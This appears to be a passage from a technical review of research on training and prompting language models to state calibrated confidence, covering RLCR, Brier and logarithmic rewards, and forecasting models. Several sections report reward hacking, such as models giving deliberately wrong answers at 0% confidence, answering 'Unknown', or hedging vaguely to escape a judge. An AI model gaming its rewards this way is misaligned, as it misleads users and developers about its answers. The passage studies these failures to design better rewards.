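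The training examples also had a flaw that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning avoids. The four models had seen the correct answers and put them in their sentences. If Qwen gave the same wrong name in all ten samples, its training example would state the right name with the high confidence Qwen had in the wrong one.

### Changing the phrases without retraining

A developer who knows that a model overuses "likely" can correct the phrase afterwards. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) treat each phrase as a distribution of probabilities, so that "maybe" is centred on 50% and fits less well towards 0% or 100%. For every pair of phrases, they calculate how much the calibration error would change if one replaced the other. An algorithm then finds a set of replacements that lowers the error without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. For example, it might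 change 30% of a model's uses of "likely" to "maybe".

The method was developed partly for radiologists, whose chest X-ray reports were compared with later evidence from CT scans. For fluid in the lungs, the recommendation was to write "may" instead of "present" or "likely". This improved calibration but merged three grades of certainty into one.

They also asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to choose from 12 likelihood phrases when answering questions. In all six comparisons, the phrases were better calibrated than the probabilities the same models stated, even before any correction. Correcting the calibration by replacing phrases cut the error on TruthfulQA from 0.22–0.28 to 0.04–0.10, but on easier science questions it helped only Gemini.

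The TruthfulQA improvement came mostly from lowering confidence on all answers. After the correction, all three models had a Brier score of 0.21. They were right about a third of the time, so using each model's accuracy as its confidence for every answer would have scored 0.22 or 0.23. Replacing phrases, like recalibrating numbers or learning new values with VOCAL, can't help a reader tell which of the "likely" answers were the doubtful ones.

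### Prompting for comparison

Prompting takes fewer resources than training and works on models whose weights are not public. For MetaFaith, Liu and colleagues had a language model write instructions for other models to reflect on their confidence. Human judges preferred answers written with these instructions to answers written without them 83% of the time.

The researchers also tried 12 other prompting techniques on five models, including worked examples, step-by-step instructions and the promise of a reward. The best average score was 0.66, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 0.59 for a simple request to hedge. No technique worked best for every model. OLMo2 13B reached 0.78 after tuning, so training seems to work better than prompting, although the two groups used different judges and question sets.

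### Is the model reading its own confidence?

A tuned model could learn to hedge from surface clues, for example by expressing doubt whenever a question contains a rare name. Yona and colleagues raise this risk in their 2026 paper on hallucinations, and the early experiments show that it is realistic. A separate language model with no access to BlenderBot's internal activity predicted the chatbot's errors almost as well as the classifier that used it.

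Lin and colleagues built a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On questions with several right answers, its Brier score was 0.297, compared with 0.290 for GPT-3's five confidence words. The gap was larger on multiplication and division, where the simple model scored 0.177 and GPT-3 scored 0.127, so GPT-3 was using more than those three features on these questions.

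Clues of this kind are still useful to a reader if they predict errors, but they become a problem when the questions or the model changes. Training examples reflect what the model knew when the researchers sampled it, and Yona and colleagues point out that later training can make the examples out of date. A model that has since learned who directed a film would still be trained to hedge its answer. Developers would have to sample again and rebuild the examples after each major change to the model.

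### Consistency or correctness as the target

The main objection to matching hedges to consistency is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it names the wrong director in all ten samples, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning trains it to call the wrong name "certain", and the answer gets a perfect score for faithfulness. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned model can still be "confidently wrong". They leave correctness to other stages of training and see their method as a way to make a model's existing beliefs visible.

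Yona and colleagues defend this division of labour. They call consistent errors "honest mistakes", which developers can fix only by giving the model more knowledge. A faithful hedge shows users whether the model would probably give the same answer again, and a model can learn to report this because consistency depends only on the model's own state. Separating right answers from wrong ones is harder. In the studies Yona and colleagues review, confidence measures usually do this with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85.

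In one simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by refusing doubtful questions, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Hedging lets it give those answers while still warning the reader that they may be wrong.

This is a good argument for hedging over refusal, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Someone who reads that an answer is "certain" will think it is true, not just that the model would repeat it. Agreement among Qwen3-8B's samples had a calibration error of 0.49 on SimpleQA, so a version of Qwen whose hedges matched that agreement perfectly would still be badly miscalibrated. Agreement did separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75.

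These figures suggest using consistency to rank the answers and correctness to set how strongly to hedge them. A developer could check a few hundred answers and if, for instance, those with full agreement are right 70% of the time, hedge them with "likely" instead of "certain". This requires some questions with known answers, and the correction may not hold for other subjects. The method also gives a consistently wrong answer the same hedge as a consistently right one.

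Some evidence suggests that matching confidence to correctness may conflict with matching wording to confidence. When Liu and colleagues applied two methods for matching confidence to correctness, faithfulness scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Scores so far below 0.5, the baseline for always sounding certain, probably mean that the confidence estimates had bunched at one end, so they are weak evidence about the wording. A third method, which rescales the model's probabilities, raised the score in about half of the cases.

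Consistency across sampled answers is a poor training target for questions about future events, where Tversky's three settings matter most. Asked whether it will rain, a model that puts the chance at 70% may answer "yes" in all ten samples, since "yes" is the better guess. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would then teach it to call the rain "certain". To learn to say "likely", the model needs a target that reflects how often such events happen.

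## Training experiments that reward accurate probabilities

To fine-tune a model on hedged examples, developers have to work out the right hedge for each example in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own number or wording, and developers score that choice once they know whether the claim was true. This also works for future events, because developers can later check how often the events a model called "likely" happened.

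### Rewards for correctness alone

The standard reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also outputs a confidence level, the reward is the same whether that level is 5% or 100%, so this training does not reward accurate confidence levels.

Rewarding correct answers changes how often the model gives each answer. Suppose option A is right for 70% of a certain kind of question and option B for the other 30%. A model that picks A with probability x earns 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) on average, which is highest when x is 1, so the reward favors always picking A. Anyone who reads x as the model's confidence will think it is certain of an answer that is wrong 30% of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on models that choose from fixed options, predicts overconfidence from this reward for the same reason.

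*SanSi* (2026) describes a small change that fixes the incentive for such models. Developers subtract from the reward the probability the model gave to the option it picked, so a right answer given 90% probability scores 0.1 and a wrong one scores −0.9. On average, training then lowers the Brier score. In three training runs, the calibration error was 0.06 to 0.09, slightly lower each time than the 0.08 to 0.10 from training directly on the known answers.

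### Scoring the answer and its confidence together

Chatbots usually write their confidence as part of the reply, so the reward has to score the written number. As shown earlier, a model that states v for an answer with probability p of being right gets an average Brier penalty of

(v − p)² + p(1 − p)

For any given answer, stating the true probability is therefore best.

A forecaster is given the event to predict, but a model answering a question chooses its answer, and therefore the probability p that the answer is right. A model that reports p as its confidence has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is zero if the answer is sure to be right or sure to be wrong. The model can therefore get a perfect score by giving a nonsensical answer with 0% confidence.

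Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, saw this happen when they used the Brier score as the only reward. Calibration became perfect and accuracy fell to zero. Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), restores the point for a right answer:

reward = c − (v − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, a model that states p as its confidence earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

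Some proper scoring rules can't replace the Brier score. At low stated confidence, the calibration penalty is larger for a right answer than for a wrong one. If the difference exceeds the 1-point bonus for a right answer, the model can gain by choosing a less likely answer. With the Brier score, the difference at confidence v is (1 − v)² − v² = 1 − 2v, which is never more than 1. With the logarithmic score, it grows without limit as v approaches 0. If natural logarithms are used, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores higher on average than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

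Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next, but could also give an invalid answer. When trained with the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. When trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. This did not happen on real questions, where the model trained with the logarithmic score was right about 60% of the time.

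### What RLCR changed

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. One version trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked evidence. Another version trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. Before stating its confidence, the model wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer.

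| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
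| Mathematics | Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy on the subjects used in training. The reward contributed more to this improvement than the written analysis did. When the correctness-only model also wrote an analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without writing an analysis.

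As with the constant speaker in the earlier table, a low calibration error doesn't show that the ratings are useful. On HotpotQA, replying 62% every time would give a Brier score of 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.24, which would account for roughly four fifths of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that RLCR did more than a constant rating would, though the extra gain is modest.

The researchers measured calibration and discrimination but did not count how many distinct ratings the models used. Their histograms are still better evidence about granularity than most studies offer. The correctness-only model put almost all its ratings between 90% and 100%. The RLCR model used the whole scale, with many ratings between 40% and 80%, and its accuracy rose with its ratings. RLCR thus restored a usable middle range with some gradation within it. It is unknown whether the model can distinguish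 60% from 65%, and the ratings in the published sample replies (25%, 40% and 60%) are all multiples of 5.

For comparison, Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31 when they told it to answer every question. This reward trains a model only to judge whether its confidence is above 50%, which is the threshold pattern described earlier.

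### Weak transfer to new subjects

On other subjects, the HotpotQA model's confidence was often far off. Its calibration error was 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time, and 0.30 on common-sense questions, where it was right 91% of the time. If the errors within each set all ran in one direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on the common-sense questions. Its confidence would then have shifted in the right direction but far too little, as if the questions were about as hard as those in training.

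Some of what the model learned may also be specific to the training task. Its AUROC was 0.80 on test questions with paragraphs removed, compared with 0.69 when all the evidence was present. It may have learned partly to notice missing paragraphs, which doesn't help with trivia questions that come without any.

The method also worked less well on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

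### Probabilities for several answers at once

A model that rates only its best answer rarely has reason to give low probabilities. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers to each question, each with its own probability. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty across the three. In one example, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

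On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the model's probabilities for its top diagnosis had a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.02 for a model trained with ordinary RLCR. These probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated but did very little to show which diagnoses were right. The top diagnosis was right 43% of the time, and the model's Brier score was 0.24, barely better than the 0.245 it would have scored by giving a probability of 43% in every case.

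On HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, the calibration error for the model's top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to give its three answers probabilities that added up to 100%, even though the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. The model had no good way to indicate that all three were probably wrong. Training did not correct this, although the reward penalized it.

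The researchers measured calibration, accuracy and the variety of answers, but not AUROC or the number of different probabilities. A model can give three different diagnoses every time while always giving them the same three probabilities.

### From numbers to words

Developers can apply the same rule to words by giving each phrase a value v and using the penalty (v − c)². A model then does best by choosing the phrase whose value is closest to the true probability.

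This training is difficult because the model learns from single outcomes, each of which is only right or wrong. An illustrative calculation, not taken from any of the studies, gives "likely" the value 0.66 and "very likely" 0.85. The penalty for "very likely" is then lower than the penalty for "likely" by 0.34² − 0.15² = 0.093 when the answer is right, and higher by 0.85² − 0.66² = 0.287 when it is wrong.

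If such answers are right 85% of the time, "very likely" has a lower average penalty by 0.85 × 0.093 − 0.15 × 0.287 = 0.036, matching the formula above, (0.66 − 0.85)². The difference between the two penalties has a standard deviation of 0.136 across outcomes. The standard error of the average difference over n outcomes is therefore 0.136/√n, which falls below 0.036 once n reaches 15.

| | True chance 85% | True chance 75% |
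|---|---|---|
| Extra penalty for "likely" (0.66) | 0.0361 | 0.0081 |
| Extra penalty for "very likely" (0.85) | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Average difference | 0.0361 | 0.0019 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| Outcomes until the difference equals one standard error | 15 | 7,500 |

When the true chance is 75%, "likely" is very slightly better, but showing this takes 7,500 outcomes. Requiring two standard errors instead of one would multiply both figures by about four.

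The number of outcomes depends only on the true chance p and the midpoint m between the two values (here 0.755):

n = p(1 − p)/(p − m)²

The number of outcomes needed to tell neighbouring levels apart rises quickly as a scale gets finer. With equally spaced levels, separating a level at 50% from its neighbour takes about 9 outcomes on a three-level scale, 49 on a seven-level scale and 10,000 on a scale with steps of one percentage point. Fine distinctions near 0% or 100% take fewer outcomes. If the true chance is 99%, rejecting 97% takes about 99 outcomes, while separating 50% from 52% takes 2,500.

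A model trained on right-or-wrong outcomes therefore learns coarse distinctions quickly and fine ones slowly. A large training set contains thousands of outcomes, but the model also has to learn which questions belong at the same level. Sampling many replies to one question helps little, because identical answers are all right or all wrong. However, a distinction that takes 7,500 outcomes to learn improves the Brier score by only 0.0019, so slow learning matters mainly to people who need more precision than that score rewards.

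### Graded targets instead of single outcomes

If the target is itself a probability, one example can show that 75% is closer to "likely" than to "very likely". Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, built such targets in three steps:

1. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how widely the meanings varied. The measure, von Neumann entropy, is low when the answers are similar and high when they differ.
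2. They used questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts the entropy into the probability that the model's answer is wrong.
3. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state that probability u for an answer it had already given. With t as the target, the reward was 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|).

The model does best by matching t, because t is already a probability. If t were 0 or 1, the plain distance in this formula would encourage extreme reports.

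| Reward | Trivia and search questions: calibration error | Trivia and search questions: AUROC | School mathematics: calibration error | School mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (with reasoning) | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Graded target | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Graded targets produced much better calibration than the Brier reward, including on mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was about the same. The large difference in calibration is surprising because the Brier reward should also lead to calibrated numbers. One possible cause is the training algorithm, which can push forecasts to extremes, as the forecasting experiments below show.

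Jenane and colleagues did not count how many distinct levels of likelihood their model expressed. Their reward limits how many a model can learn from it, because any report within 5 points of the target earns the maximum. A model could therefore earn full reward with only ten values, spaced 10 points apart. The targets also don't distinguish consistently wrong answers from consistently right ones, a weakness shared by hedge tables built from sampled answers.

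### Rewards based on what readers conclude

Developers can reward a text based on the forecasts readers make from it, instead of fixing a value for each phrase. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 7B in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its texts let readers make calibrated forecasts.

They first sampled several paragraphs on each topic and had another model merge them into one, stating confidence in each claim to match how often it appeared. Fine-tuning on the merged paragraphs taught Llama to express confidence. In the reinforcement learning stage, Llama wrote a paragraph about the topic of a trivia question. A second model, acting as the reader, listed the possible answers it found in the paragraph and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer.

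The logarithmic score discourages deliberately wrong paragraphs because it rewards probability placed on the true answer. Such a paragraph gives the true answer almost no probability, so it gets a very low reward. In RLCR, by contrast, a wrong answer with 0% confidence has no calibration penalty.

The trained model was much better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, and at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, the result also generalized to science questions, biomedical questions and biographies. Llama's calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, although GPT-4 had far more knowledge.

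Band and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence to rule out the possibility that confidence was constant. Readers' forecasts covered a wide range of confidence, and more confident forecasts were more accurate. The researchers measured accuracy and calibration, but did not count how many levels of likelihood the text expressed.

The experiment provides less evidence about words than the paper's title suggests, because many of the confidence statements were percentages, which readers were unlikely to misunderstand. A sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne includes "75% confidence", "50% likelihood" and "90% confidence", as well as the phrase "I am uncertain". Band and colleagues did not determine how closely people and models agree on what vaguer phrases mean.

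### Rewarding hedges, and keeping their meaning stable

A few methods reward hedges more directly. Damani and colleagues describe LACIE (2024), in which a speaker model's reward depends on how confident it sounds to a listener model. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) aims to make wording match a model's own confidence. One of its procedures gives an editing model a list of suitable hedges for each confidence range and instructs it to remove repetition without changing the confidence conveyed. Such a list limits granularity because hedges within a range are interchangeable.

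Models can also use hedges to cheat, by giving vague answers that a judge can't fault. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, discourages this by reducing the reward for captions that hedge more than about once per 90 words. Naming two possible colours for an object counts as a hedge, for example. The allowance depends on the caption's length, so a model describing a blurred photograph gets no more hedges than one describing a sharp photograph.

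To reward a model for using hedges accurately, developers must assign each hedge a probability. If they base it on how often the model's own answers with that hedge are right, almost any consistent usage looks calibrated. A model could learn to write "unlikely" for answers that are right 90% of the time and still score well, even though readers would be misled. GPT-3 similarly learned to use first names as confidence levels.

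Values based on human readings prevent this, but only for the phrases people have rated. Tao and colleagues point out that earlier researchers checked their automatic judges against a survey covering just 18 expressions. A model rewarded by such a judge may learn to use unusual wordings or combinations that the judge scores differently from human readers. Band and colleagues faced a similar risk because their simulated reader was trained on paragraphs written before reinforcement learning. They added a penalty for moving too far from the earlier style and then tested the final model on people.

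Readers also disagree with each other. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each hedge a distribution of perceived confidence instead of a single value, although the ratings come from a group of language models and not from people. A reward could average the Brier penalty over such a distribution. If readers' values have mean m and standard deviation s, the average penalty is

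(m − p)² + s² + p(1 − p)

If the probabilities readers assign to a phrase had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the phrase would incur an extra penalty of 0.0225, even if their mean were right. The reward would therefore favour phrases that readers agree on, and it would favour percentages over most words.

### Forecasting models trained on resolved questions

Questions about events avoid the loophole in the Brier score, because the model can't choose what it forecasts. They also call for both low and high probabilities. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, each with earlier news headlines. The reward was the negative Brier score. In a second round, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

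On 1,265 later questions, the best system combined seven forecasts per question. Its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price. Its calibration error was 0.062, down from 0.089.

Details of the training algorithm had a large effect on the range of forecasts. The standard algorithm, GRPO, samples several forecasts for the same question, compares their rewards and divides the differences by their spread. Between forecasts of 60% and 80%, the Brier score favours 80% by 0.12 if the event happens and 60% by 0.28 if it does not, so 80% is the better forecast only when the true chance is above 70%. Dividing by the spread makes the two gaps equal, so 80% does better on average whenever the chance is above 50%. The Brier score then no longer rewards accurate probabilities, and training pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

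Turtel and colleagues saw this effect. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 100. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. For a model trained on the larger set, with extra penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, it was 13.1%. These shares are the closest measure of granularity in any of the forecasting studies, but they only show how often forecasts fall near the ends of the scale, not how many values the model uses in between.

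Repeating questions causes a similar problem. After a model has seen the outcome, the best forecast for that question is 0 or 100, so the reward favours memorizing it. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once for this reason. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that extreme forecasts after long training probably mean the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. *AlphaBet* notes that developers who use the logarithmic score and set a minimum probability to avoid infinite penalties lose the exact guarantee that honest forecasts score best.

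Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions made from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model had to name an answer and give its probability, so its choice of answer mattered as well as the probability. When trained with the reward they call "Brier score", which is the same as the full RLCR reward, the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero in about 40% of samples.

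This happens because the average reward is p². Raising a guess's chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the reward, so the model has little to gain from trying on hard questions. Chandak and colleagues added another point for a right answer, which raises the gain to 0.0575. "Unknown" then appeared in about 4% of samples, and accuracy improved. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still earns the highest average reward by reporting its probability honestly.

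On 302 questions about May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA and two sets of harder exam questions, which is a better sign of transfer than the RLCR results. Training on news may have helped because news covers many subjects and provides both easy and hard questions. The researchers measured accuracy, Brier score, calibration and the consistency of related forecasts, but not the number of levels.

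*FutureWorld* (2026) takes the same approach to questions that are still open. The model searches for news, makes a forecast and receives its reward once the outcome is known. Tests on 500 questions after each of eight days of training showed that both accuracy and Brier score improved. These measures also don't show how many distinct levels of probability the model uses.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparing such training with simple recalibration, using the same model, data and computing power. The comparison would be most informative about granularity if researchers also counted the levels each method produced and checked that events at neighbouring levels happened at different rates. Recalibration can't add levels, so any additional informative levels would have to come from the training.
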